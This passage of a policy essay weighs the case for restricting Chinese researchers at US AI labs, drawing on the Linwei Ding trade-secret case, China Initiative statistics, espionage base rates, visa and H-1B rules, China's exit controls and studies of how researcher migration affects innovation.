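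Security specialists count insiders as a threat. In a 2024 study, the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways of stealing model weights, some of which rely on employees, and recommended giving fewer people access to them. Banks and Grassley also cite an April 2025 report that found several weaknesses in frontier laboratories' defences against Chinese spying. Neither point depends on insiders being foreign.

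People usually cite China's 2017 National Intelligence Law to support the second premise. Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026) describes it as requiring Chinese companies to assist state intelligence work. Its wording also covers citizens, so a Chinese researcher who refused to help might be breaking Chinese law. But the law's existence doesn't show how often officials ask for help. To enforce it against someone in California, officials would also need leverage, such as the person's parents or property in China or their plans to return.

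According to the senators, the April 2025 report found that the Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as a matter of policy, and that Chinese authorities intimidate some who work on frontier AI abroad. Few victims would report this, so a lack of court cases about coercion is only weak evidence that it's rare. But the same finding is a problem for the fourth premise, because an American citizen with parents in Shanghai is open to much the same pressure as a Chinese citizen, and a screen by nationality would clear the American. A screen by ancestry would cover both, but American employment law generally forbids it.

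Inducement is better documented, because talent programmes advertise. Most recruits in the studies of Young Thousand Talents took an award and moved to China, which is usually legal. An award becomes a security problem when a recruit hides it from an American employer or wins it by offering the employer's property.

### Linwei Ding and Google's files

The most important AI case so far began as an espionage case but is, for now, a theft case. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer for its supercomputing data centres. Prosecutors said he copied 1,255 documents, some 14,000 pages, to a personal cloud account between the spring of 2022 and the spring of 2023, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic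 Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026) refers to more than 2,000 pages containing trade secrets. Those pages described Google's custom AI chips and network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and then founded his own, Zhisuan. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In late 2023 he applied to a government talent plan in Shanghai, saying he would help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure. That December, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

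Prosecutors charged Ding twice for each of seven categories of secret, once with theft of trade secrets and once with economic espionage. Theft carries up to ten years in prison per count. Economic espionage carries up to 15, and prosecutors must also prove that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body tied to it. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled before the trial that the foreign government need not have sponsored the theft, according to Courthouse News Service. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts.

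Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August Judge Chhabria threw out the seven espionage counts and kept the other seven. A major reason was that Ding had finished copying by the spring of 2023, but the evidence that he hoped to work with bodies controlled by the Chinese government came from that autumn. The judge also found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, or that he meant to give secrets to anyone in it. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as writing that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government."

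On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing his conviction.

The Justice Department had called the January verdict the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, so the August ruling left it with no such conviction from that trial or any earlier one. The senators' letter, written in April, relied on the department's account of Ding's motives.

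Even with the acquittal, the Chinese state would have benefited if Zhisuan had built its supercomputer for state-controlled customers, whatever Ding intended when he copied the files. Governments can also reasonably act on weaker evidence than a criminal court requires. In October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Beijing startup investor MiraclePlus, and three entities connected with MiraclePlus, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

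### Did the files help anyone?

The third premise gets little support from Ding's case. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that his lawyer told the jury he never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them. The lawyer had an interest in saying so, but the prosecution's evidence also consisted of plans and promises to investors, with no working supercomputer. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge as calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

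A more capable thief might have gained more from the same documents. A chip design is of limited use to a country that struggles to manufacture such chips, and the Soviet bomb project still took years even with Fuchs's description. The software for coordinating thousands of chips would probably have been the most useful part, since an experienced Chinese team could have adapted it to the chips it had.

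Anyone with stolen weights and enough chips could run the model immediately, but the weights alone would not let them build its successor. A stolen model's value depends on how far ahead it is of models that anyone can already download. If it is six months ahead, most of the gain is a six-month head start, although that could matter a great deal for hacking or weapons work.

### Thieves without a foreign state, and professors without a theft

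Some of the most serious trade secret thefts are between companies in the same country. Anthony Levandowski took secrets from Google's self-driving car programme, now called Waymo, before leaving for a job at Uber. The judge called it the biggest trade secret crime he had ever seen and sentenced Levandowski to 18 months, according to the Justice Department. The sentence was 50% longer than Ding's, though President Trump pardoned Levandowski in January 2021. The theft moved know-how from one Californian company to another, so it hurt Google but may not have reduced American capability.

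In Ding's case, private gain and foreign benefit were hard to separate, which is probably common. An engineer who wants to get rich in China will naturally tell investors and officials that the company serves national goals. Prosecutors can read slides that make this claim as evidence of loyalty to the state or as salesmanship. Law360's *USA v. Ding* records Judge Chhabria saying in 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors wouldn't have brought the case if it had involved a different country, although he let it go to trial.

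Citizenship doesn't separate the dangerous cases from the harmless ones either. Chenguang Gong, a citizen of both the United States and China, transferred more than 3,600 files from a research company near Los Angeles, including files on technology for detecting missile launches. He pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets and was sentenced to 46 months in prison, according to the Justice Department. His case did not involve AI, but a rule against employing foreigners would not have excluded him.

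A third group of defendants was never accused of stealing anything. Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, faced charges of hiding a post at a Chinese university from NASA, which had funded his research. The jury couldn't agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 a judge acquitted him. According to MIT Technology Review, the case was meant to be a victory for the government's campaign against spies but turned attention to the FBI instead.

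Hidden ties still matter, because an agency that funds a professor full-time is entitled to know about a second laboratory in Beijing, and secrecy about one can be an early sign of something worse. In a 2019 report for the National Science Foundation, JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, found real cases of undisclosed foreign commitments but could not tell how common they were. It advised universities and agencies to treat such cases as breaches of research integrity, like undeclared conflicts of interest, and to keep fundamental research open to foreigners.

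That advice suits research meant for publication, but it doesn't settle what a company should do about training recipes it wants to keep secret. The line between the two may be moving. Rowe (2023), in *Academic Economic Espionage?*, counts the prosecutions of professors among several signs that the law is coming to treat more academic work as property.

### The China Initiative's record

The Justice Department pursued all three kinds of case under the China Initiative, which it started in November 2018 to counter Chinese theft of American technology. It never published a complete list of the cases, so MIT Technology Review built its own database, which had 77 cases and about 150 defendants by December 2021. Only 19 of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. That law also covers ordinary trade secret theft, so at most a quarter of the cases alleged espionage for a state.

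About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted by then. Some cases were still open and some defendants were in China, out of reach of American courts, so the remaining cases weren't all failed prosecutions.

Wray's rate of one new case every 12 hours comes to about 2,200 investigations over three years, or nearly 30 for every case in the database. Counterintelligence investigations often end without a trial because the evidence is too secret to use or a warning is enough. Most of the 2,200 may therefore have had some basis, but they can't be counted as 2,200 spies.

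The department's own summary, *Information About the Department of Justice's China Initiative* (2021), gives two figures that politicians often repeat. About 80% of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and about 60% of trade secret cases had some connection to China. These figures are good evidence that China is the main foreign state involved in the cases America prosecutes, but they don't measure how likely a Chinese researcher is to be a spy. If eight of ten thieves work for China, the share is 80% whether America has ten thousand Chinese researchers or a million. The 80% figure also counts allegations rather than findings, so it would have included Ding's charges.

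*Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* (Kim, 2018) examined a random sample of 136 cases brought under the Economic Espionage Act between 1997 and 2015, with 187 defendants, and used names to identify those of Asian descent. Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely as others to be innocent. Researchers have to infer innocence from outcomes such as dropped charges, and Kim allows for harmless explanations of the disparity as well as prejudice. If investigators do act on weaker evidence when a suspect is Chinese, they will accuse more innocent Chinese people and also catch a larger share of the guilty ones.

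The department ended the Initiative in February 2022, after a months-long review. Civil rights groups had complained that it created a climate of fear among Asian Americans (Michigan Public, 2022). Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, announced the decision in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022). His main reason was that grouping the cases under one label had helped create a "harmful perception" that the department set a lower standard for China cases or viewed people with Chinese ties differently (WorldECR, 2022). He also wanted an approach that covered other hostile states. Olsen did not say that the threat from China had shrunk, and he promised to keep prosecuting.

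### The risk per person

The libertarian Cato Institute (2021) counted people identified by the authorities as having committed espionage or related crimes in the United States between 1990 and 2019. People born in China were the largest foreign-born group, with 184 people, or 12.4% of the total. A native-born American's chance of being identified as having committed such a crime was about 1 in 13.1 million a year.

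The same figures give a rough risk for people born in China. An average of perhaps 1.3 million of them lived in the United States over those 30 years, so 184 spies works out to about 1 in 210,000 a year. That's about 60 times the native-born rate but still very small, so people on either side of the debate over restrictions can cite an accurate figure.

Neither number is specific to AI researchers. The population includes children, pensioners and many workers with no access to valuable technology, so the risk among people who do have access must be higher in every group. The count of spies also covers more than espionage. Many of the 172 Mexicans in it had sold weapons to drug cartels, and many of the 84 Iranians had broken the embargo on Iran.

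The usual reply to such figures is that they include only people who got caught. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute accepts this and told MIT Technology Review that nobody knows how many people have committed or attempted economic espionage. CSIS, a Washington think tank, lists known Chinese espionage incidents since 2000 and thinks its list probably understates the problem.

Suppose the authorities catch only one spy in a hundred. The risk for someone born in China rises to about 1 in 2,100 a year, and a company with 300 such employees should expect a spy about every seven years, which a careful company would plan for. But undercounting affects every group, so it changes the comparison between them only if the authorities catch a larger share of spies in some groups than in others. If they look hardest at Chinese people, the true ratio is below 60.

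Rules about foreign staff would not have prevented two other cases on the CSIS list. In one, hackers took nuclear weapons data from a naval base. In the other, a former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which employs American citizens, was arrested.

### Screening 10,000 people

A group can be much riskier than average and still be a poor target for screening, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that American frontier laboratories have 10,000 technical staff, of whom 3,000 are Chinese nationals. Ten of the staff would pass secrets to the Chinese state, and eight of those are Chinese nationals. A Chinese national is therefore about nine times as likely as other staff to pass secrets.

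A nationality screen excludes all 3,000. It removes eight spies and 2,992 innocent people, or 374 innocent people for each spy.

The alternative is to look for suspicious conduct, such as an undeclared second job or copying thousands of files for no obvious reason. Suppose these checks flag 60% of spies and 1% of innocent staff.

| Who gets flagged | People flagged | Spies among them | Innocent people per spy | Spies missed |
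|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Chinese nationals | 3,000 | 8 | 374 | 2 |
| Anyone with suspicious conduct | about 106 | 6 | about 17 | 4 |
| Chinese nationals with suspicious conduct | about 35 | 4.8 | about 6 | 5.2 |

Innocent people also lose less under conduct checks, because a flag leads to some questions instead of the loss of a job.

The last row is the best argument for considering nationality. When someone's conduct is already suspicious, belonging to the riskier group makes guilt more likely. But checking only that group misses more spies, and an intelligence service that noticed this practice would recruit people outside the group.

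A company could also combine the two policies, running conduct checks on everyone and excluding Chinese nationals. The exclusion would remove the 3.2 spies among them whom the checks had missed, along with another 2,962 innocent people, or about 926 for each extra spy.

The nationality screen would still perform poorly even if spies had been undercounted. If there were 100 spies instead of ten, with the same split, the screen would exclude about 37 innocent people for each spy, while conduct checks would flag fewer than two innocent people for each spy.

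The example's weak point is its assumption that checks catch 60% of spies. Google failed to stop Ding during roughly a year of copying. If checks caught only 10%, they would find one spy out of ten and flag 100 innocent people. That ratio of 100 to one is still better than 374 to one, but nine spies would remain at work. Checks may also come too late, since a spy needs to copy the weights only once. Anyone who thinks a single stolen model would be a disaster has a fair reason to distrust checks.

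Limiting access deals with this better than exclusion because nobody has to guess who the spies are. Suppose only 500 of the 10,000 can reach the weights and the most valuable training methods, and spies are twice as likely as other staff to be among them. Then one spy has access instead of ten. Nobody loses a job, although people work more slowly when they can't draw on what their colleagues know. Extra vetting is much cheaper for 500 people than for 10,000, and it can cover debts, undisclosed employers and pressure on relatives abroad, regardless of nationality.

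Whether excluding people is worth the cost depends on what they would have contributed. If each excluded researcher were worth $2 million a year more than a replacement, the first screen in the table would cost about $750 million a year for each spy it removed. A company might pay that to protect a model worth tens of billions, but only if it had no cheaper way to do so. Excluding employees also would not stop foreign developers from getting much of the same knowledge by breaking into networks or by copying a model's behaviour through its outputs, neither of which requires anyone on the staff.

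Some of the premises are therefore better supported than others. Some foreign researchers have valuable secrets, and it would be surprising if Chinese intelligence never tried to get them. There is little public evidence that insiders have already added much to Chinese frontier capability. The fourth premise is the weakest, because the danger someone poses depends on their access, conduct and exposure to pressure, and nationality is a crude proxy for all three.

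### Eighteen days in June

The US government restricted access to frontier models by nationality in June 2026, though not because of spying by staff. According to a letter from five senators (Senator Schiff's office, 2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The department cited a national security concern, which officials later described as a narrow way to bypass a model's safeguards.

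Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models worldwide. The department lifted the last of the controls on 30 June.

An employer knows the nationality of its own staff, so a rule for employees alone would be easier to apply. It could still be very disruptive. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so an engineer barred from using the newest models can't do the same job as a colleague who is allowed to use them.

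## What restrictions on foreign researchers have done

The order that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's newest models lasted 18 days. Most restrictions on foreign researchers last longer and take effect earlier, when someone applies for a visa or a job. American courts have blocked several of the newest restrictions, so the rules officials were enforcing in late 2026 differ a lot from those they have announced. China has begun to stop some of its own AI researchers from leaving.

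### Refusals, delays and revocations

The American rule aimed most directly at Chinese researchers is Proclamation 10043, which President Trump signed on 29 May 2020. It keeps out Chinese graduate students and researchers who have had ties to organisations that support China's military programmes, according to Fragomen's *Presidential Proclamation Suspends Entry of Certain Chinese F and J Nonimmigrants* (2020). The White House (2020) argued that the Chinese authorities use some of these students and researchers to collect intellectual property. Undergraduates are exempt. The State Department has not clearly defined the rule's categories, according to Binghamton University, which was still advising students about the rule in January 2026. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, estimated in 2021 that the rule could block 3,000 to 5,000 of the roughly 19,000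 Chinese students who start American graduate programmes in science and engineering each year.

Other applicants are delayed by security checks. The Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026) explains that a consular officer who needs more information can't hold an application open, so the officer formally refuses it while the checks continue. Most courts let applicants sue over unreasonable delay in such cases. The State Department can also revoke a visa at any time, even after the holder has arrived. It reportedly revoked over 100,000 visas in the first year of Trump's second term, including thousands of student visas.

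In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the United States would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in "critical fields" (Ambrose, *US to 'Aggressively Revoke' Visas Held by Chinese Students*, 2025). The administration backed off during trade talks with China, according to the Migration Policy Institute, a Washington think tank. Trump later said the United States would admit 600,000 Chinese students.

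Chinese students received 40,034 F-1 visas, the main US student visa, between May and August 2025, down from 61,075 in the same months of 2024, according to Caixin's *特朗普再上台后中国留学生获签数量大减 美全球学签拒签率达十年最高* (2026). A worldwide freeze on visa interviews from 27 May to 26 June caused part of the fall. Visas for Indian students fell by 62%, according to The PIE News (2026), though Rubio's threat had concerned only China. General obstacles therefore probably reduced arrivals more than rules aimed at Chinese espionage did.

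A ban on most entry from 39 countries, including Iran and Nigeria but not China or India, remains in force, according to the American Institute of Physics guide *Visa and immigration policy*. On 14 September 2026 a court postponed a rule that would admit students for a fixed period instead of for as long as their studies last, according to Binghamton University's *Government Actions*.

### The H-1B cap and the $100,000 fee

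Graduates who want to stay and work often need an H-1B visa. Companies compete for 65,000 of these a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to PTI's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). Universities are exempt from the cap.

In September 2025 Trump added a $100,000 fee for new H-1B workers. Officials clarified a month later that the fee applied only to people outside the United States. Google would have had to pay it to bring in a researcher from Toronto, but not to hire a Chinese student finishing a doctorate at Stanford.

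According to AIP, a judge in Washington upheld the fee in December 2025, but a judge in Massachusetts ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax. Trump extended the fee for another year in September, and a third judge issued an injunction against it on 30 September. The Department of Homeland Security has suspended the fee while the litigation continues.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) would go further by charging $103,265 for every application that counts towards the cap. Brown University (2026) warned its students that this would include recent graduates already in the country. The proposal had not taken effect by late November, and AIP expects lawsuits because the law limits immigration fees to the cost of providing the service.

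The new fee would come to about $34,000 a year over the three years of a first H-1B visa, which is small beside the pay of a leading AI researcher but large for a startup or a university spin-off. It might even help the biggest AI companies, because demand for H-1B visas normally exceeds the cap. If the fee deterred employers who pay less, the remaining applicants would have a better chance of getting a visa.

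### Limits on what foreign staff may see

Under American export law, an employer who shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States is also making a *deemed export* to that person's country, and may need a licence. Permanent residents and published research are exempt. The rule is decades old, and how much it restricts an AI company depends on which technologies the Commerce Department controls. The department's June order to Anthropic used the same idea when it made access to a finished model depend on the user's nationality.

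Companies can also set their own limits on foreign researchers, for example by refusing to sponsor visas. Senators Banks and Grassley had to ask AI companies which jobs were closed to Chinese nationals, which suggests that any such rules are mostly confidential. Nobody has measured how such rules affect a laboratory's output.

Government laboratories have clearer rules. In 2024 Congress barred Chinese citizens from working without a waiver at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the three nuclear weapons laboratories. Senator Cotton and other senior Republicans want to extend the restriction to all 17 of the Energy Department's national laboratories, according to Ambrose.

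### Permission to leave China

In March 2025 Chinese officials reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States. By May 2026 people on strategically important AI projects at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official permission to go abroad, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. In September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some founders and executives now needed permission too, even for short trips. Its unnamed sources said the list of people affected would grow, according to InternetUA's summary, *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026).

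These controls began informally. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes the approval requirement as an exit ban in practice, without judicial review. New exit rules took effect on 15 September 2026. They let officials stop people from leaving if they might endanger China's industrial or technological security, according to 吳 (2026), *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* reports that rules on outbound investment, in force since 1 July, also limit companies' ability to send technical staff abroad.

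The best-known case involves Manus, an AI agent startup that Meta bought for $2 billion in 2025. Two of its founders, who were based in Singapore, met with officials in Beijing in March 2026. The officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them they couldn't leave China, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). The government later made Meta undo the purchase.

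It is too early to measure the effects of China's exit controls, but they could work against the country. A researcher in California considering a job in Beijing now has to weigh the risk of being unable to leave again. Ambitious students in China also have a reason to go abroad before they are important enough to need permission. The controls may therefore keep more of today's senior staff in China while reducing the number of researchers who return. They also prevent the short visits through which know-how can spread.

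### Jobs that followed the researchers

*How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (Britta Glennon, 2024) examines what American multinationals did when they couldn't get enough H-1B visas. The visa cap fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, which affected companies much more if they relied on the visas. In 2007 and 2008 the government also had to choose among applications by lottery, so it was random which companies got too few. Glennon combined these events with confidential data on companies' foreign offices.

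The companies employed about 0.4 more people abroad for each visa they failed to get, and the most international companies employed about 0.9 more. The extra jobs went mainly to China, India and Canada.

A frontier AI company with offices in London and Toronto probably resembles the second group. It can employ a rejected applicant in Toronto with access to the same American data centres, so the researcher's own output may fall very little. The company keeps its employee and researchers nearby in Canada can learn from them, but the United States loses most of that local benefit. A startup with a single office in San Francisco doesn't have this option.

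Glennon's estimates cover many occupations and a period before deep learning. American AI companies would be much less willing to move sensitive work to China today, so India and Canada are more likely to benefit.

### Collaboration under investigation

In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, began investigating scientists for undisclosed foreign ties, mostly to China. *The Impact of US-China Tensions on US Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) followed more than 113,000 American scientists from 2010 to 2021. It compared those who had worked with colleagues in China, whom the investigations mainly threatened, with those whose foreign collaborators were elsewhere.

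After 2018, the scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive than the others. The decline was greater when the measure of productivity included each paper's impact, and it was largest in fields that depended heavily on NIH money or had many joint projects with China. The pandemic may have contributed, because China closed its borders for longer than most countries did.

Chinese research also suffered. In *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2023) compared researchers in China who had previously written papers with Americans to those who had written with Europeans. After the China Initiative began, the average quality of the first group's papers and co-authors fell. The declines were largest for the most productive researchers and those in fields led by Americans.

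*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that scientists with Chinese names in the United States became 2% to 6% less productive as tensions rose. Researchers in China cited American work much less, but their average productivity didn't fall. This seems to conflict with the earlier findings, but both can be true if most researchers in China had never depended on American colleagues, so that only the well-connected minority became less productive. That minority matters more for frontier research than the average researcher does.

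An AI researcher who gives up a joint project with China can still read DeepSeek's papers and download its models, so the loss of knowledge may be smaller than in biology. But the researcher could lose as much as a biologist would if the best collaborator for the project was in Beijing.

### More departures, and fewer arrivals

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) used the addresses on scientific papers to track scientists of Chinese descent who had started their careers in the United States. About 900 left in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, and around two thirds of the 2021 group went to China. Departures had been rising before the China Initiative began, and Chinese universities were improving throughout, so American policy can't explain the whole increase.

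The same researchers surveyed 1,304 professors of Chinese origin at American universities. About 72% didn't feel safe as academic researchers, 61% had thought about leaving the country, and 45% wanted to avoid applying for federal grants. Worried people may have been more likely to answer. Still, the figure for grants suggests a loss of research that wouldn't show up in migration counts, because these professors stayed in their jobs.

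Yet 87 of the 100 Chinese-educated AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed were still at American institutions after six years. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because one is a number of people and the other is a rate. Losing 13 of 100 researchers over six years is a loss of about 2.3% a year. If the United States had 110,000 scientists of Chinese descent (an invented figure), 2,621 departures would be about 2.4% of them.

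AI researchers also had better reasons to stay. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 41 of the 87 worked at American companies, where they had high pay, plentiful compute and no need for federal grants. All of the 100 had published at NeurIPS by 2019, so many had probably obtained permanent residence before the newest visa rules. Many of the people Xie and colleagues counted as leaving were early in their careers, and their right to remain was less secure.

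Students who haven't yet moved are easier to deter than those already in the country. Flynn and colleagues found that between 2016 and 2019, graduate students with Chinese names became 16% less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4% less likely to stay afterwards. Many went to other English-speaking countries instead. The decline came before Proclamation 10043, so it didn't require a formal ban.

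The NeurIPS counts show how much the destination of Chinese-educated researchers has changed.

| Where Chinese-educated NeurIPS authors were based | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 56% | 21% |
| China | 37% | 69% |
| Elsewhere | 7% | 10% |

Departures can't explain most of the fall in the American share. If a tenth of the researchers in the United States had gone to China and nothing else had changed, the share would have dropped from 56% to about 50%. The rest of the fall came from new researchers working in China when they published. Some of them would have stayed even if visas had been easy to get, because China now has many more good laboratories and American universities have a limited number of places. A Chinese student at Princeton considering a job at ByteDance told Nikkei, in an article republished by KrASIA, "I can work on the frontier of AI development back in China,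 too."

Missing arrivals could eventually outweigh departures, according to a rough calculation. Chinese students received about 21,000 fewer visas in the summer of 2025 than a year earlier. About 80% of Chinese students who earn American doctorates in science and engineering are still in the United States ten years later, according to figures that Ambrose cites. If 1% of the missing students would have become top-tier AI researchers, and they would have stayed at that rate, the country would eventually have about 170 fewer such researchers because of that one summer. By comparison, about 50 Chinese-educated researchers leave for China each year, based on the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found and Carnegie's sample scaled up to all NeurIPS authors. The 1% is a guess, and some students may only have postponed their plans. The loss would also take years to appear, since few of these students would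 have published at NeurIPS before 2028.

Total enrolment includes students who arrived in earlier years, so it can understate a fall in new arrivals. Times Higher Education's *Visa concerns blamed as overseas student numbers fall by fifth in US* reports that the number of Chinese students in 2024–25 was 29% below its peak in 2019–20.

### NeurIPS and the sanctions list

Restrictions can also come from organisations trying to obey the law. In March 2026 NeurIPS, the conference used for the main counts of AI talent, published rules that barred submissions from institutions under American sanctions. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* named Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among the companies affected. Senior Chinese researchers resigned from conference roles, and the China Computer Federation told its members to disengage unless NeurIPS changed the rules, according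 to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology, the country's largest scientific federation, announced a boycott of NeurIPS. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and said its handbook had mistakenly linked to a government search tool covering many more organisations than the conference was legally required to exclude. It blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. The corrected policy matches those of other international conferences.

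The episode had effects beyond the four days it lasted. The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) reported in April that Chinese professional bodies had withdrawn travel funding for scientists going to NeurIPS, and that some Chinese scientists had refused to help oversee its reviews. China has more NeurIPS authors than any other country, so a full boycott would have removed a large part of the conference.

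The dispute will make the next talent count harder to interpret. The 2026 conference opens in Sydney on 6 December. If China's share of authors falls, some of the fall may come from researchers sending their papers elsewhere rather than from migration.

### Losses that governments intended

Supporters of restrictions can accept most of these findings. Proclamation 10043 is working as intended if it stops a scientist at a Chinese military university from working with an American laboratory, but the missing papers still count as a loss in a study of publications.

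Publication data also can't show whether restrictions protected secrets. If a rule stopped someone from copying a company's training methods, no paper or patent would record it. The five studies measure harms but not the main benefit that governments claim, so on their own they can't show that restrictions do more harm than good.

Supporters and universities disagree about how large that benefit is. Jim Risch, chair of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said that Chinese students "get debriefed" when they go home and that the government can pressure their families. Maria Zuber, an MIT professor who helped lead a national roundtable on research security, told Congress she knew of no evidence that such pressure had caused a significant loss of scientific information. If the 80% stay rate holds, the concern about debriefing applies to about one in five Chinese doctoral graduates in science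 and engineering, although those who stay can still be pressured.

Sheehan told Nikkei it was "very difficult to imagine" that losses from theft could match what Chinese researchers contribute, which he put at a quarter to a third of American AI research. That is a strong argument against excluding all Chinese researchers. It applies less to a narrow rule, which should be judged by what the people it excludes would have contributed and what they might have taken.

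Targeted rules should keep out fewer people than broad ones, and the numbers fit this. Even the high estimate for Proclamation 10043 is 5,000 students a year, under a quarter of the fall in Chinese student visas in the summer of 2025. But a rule can deter people it doesn't cover, especially if they can't tell whether it applies to them. MIT refuses postdoctoral researchers from seven named Chinese universities with close military ties, so applicants can check before they apply. Someone whose former university might fall under Proclamation 10043 may not learn whether it does until they reach the consulate, and can avoid the risk by applying to Toronto or staying in Beijing.

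## Adding up the gains and losses between countries

A researcher who settles in Toronto or Beijing instead of Boston changes what at least two countries can do, but most studies measure the effect on only one. Prato's model of inventors in the United States and the European Union calculates the effects on both together. Prato built it for patenting in general, so it needs some adjustment to apply to frontier AI.

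### Prato's two economies

In the model, productivity grows because inventors sell improvements to firms in the country where they live. Each year an inventor goes through three steps:

1. The inventor has about a 5% chance of a useful meeting with another inventor, in either country. The meeting multiplies the inventor's talent by the other person's output raised to the power 0.53. Meeting someone whose output is 2, for example, raises talent by about 44%.
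2. The inventor decides where to live. At home, output equals talent. Abroad, it equals talent plus a personal bonus or penalty, which represents how well the work there suits that person and which drifts from year to year.
3. The inventor produces inventions and sells them.

Inventors move abroad because their inventions earn more there, the work suits them better, or they can learn from better colleagues. They return when the personal benefit of being abroad falls far enough. Talented inventors gain most from higher earnings and good colleagues, so they tend to go to the leading economy, which makes it an even better place to learn. The United States admits only a limited number of Europeans each year.

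The less productive economy also copies the leader, closing about 1.1% of the productivity gap a year. In the long run both economies therefore grow at the same rate, which is the leader's rate of innovation. The follower's own innovation determines only how far behind it stays:

follower's productivity ÷ leader's productivity = c ÷ (c + leader's innovation − follower's innovation)

Here c is the copying rate. With innovation of 1.25% a year in the United States and 1.14% in Europe, European productivity settles at about 91% of the American level. Losing inventors can therefore make a country grow faster even as it falls further behind.

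### What happened to migrants and their collaborators

Prato took the model's main numbers from patents filed at the European Patent Office. To measure the effect of moving, she matched 855 Europeans who went to the United States, and 490 Americans who went to Europe, with similar inventors who never moved. The inventors in each pair came from the same country, first patented in the same year and had the same number of patents so far.

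Migrants' gain in yearly patents was 33% overall, 29% for Europeans and 40% for Americans. Prato doesn't claim that moving caused all of it. The gain was largest right after the move and then shrank, as the model predicts for people who leave when a foreign job suits them unusually well.

Emigrants' collaborators who were left behind gained 16% compared with the collaborators of similar inventors who hadn't moved. The gain was smaller for Europeans (11%) than for Americans (22%), and larger among the roughly 9% of collaborators who kept working with the emigrant. It remained when Prato left out patents written jointly with the emigrant, and when she looked only at emigrants who had changed employer.

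### Three policies

Prato then changed one feature of the model at a time. The table gives rates in percent a year.

| | European innovation | American innovation | Long-run growth of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things are | 1.14 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Nobody can migrate | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Nobody learns from anyone | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.13 |

In Prato's model, ending migration between the US and Europe cuts growth in both economies from 1.25% a year to 1.18%. Europe innovates slightly more because its most talented people stay, but it has less American innovation to copy. The gap between the two economies eventually closes, but only because Prato assumes that they have equal populations and equally talented inventors.

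In the simulation behind the last row, all learning between inventors stops, including between two inventors in Munich who have never left Germany. The 10% fall in growth therefore greatly overstates what Europe learns from its emigrants. *What happens when inventors migrate?*, a summary of the research in Microeconomic Insights, describes the row as the effect of emigrants no longer sharing knowledge with former collaborators, which is only part of what the simulation removes.

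The other two simulations change policy. In one, Europe cuts the tax rate for foreign and returning inventors from 40% to 36.5%, enough to end the brain drain. In the other, the United States doubles the number of European inventors it admits each year, much as doubling the H-1B programme might.

| | European tax cut | Doubled American admissions |
|---|---|---|
| European innovation after 25 years | +3% | −5% |
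| American innovation after 25 years | −3% | +5% |
| Long-run growth of both | −3% | +4% |
| European welfare | +0.7% | −1.2% |
| American welfare | −0.9% | +0.3% |

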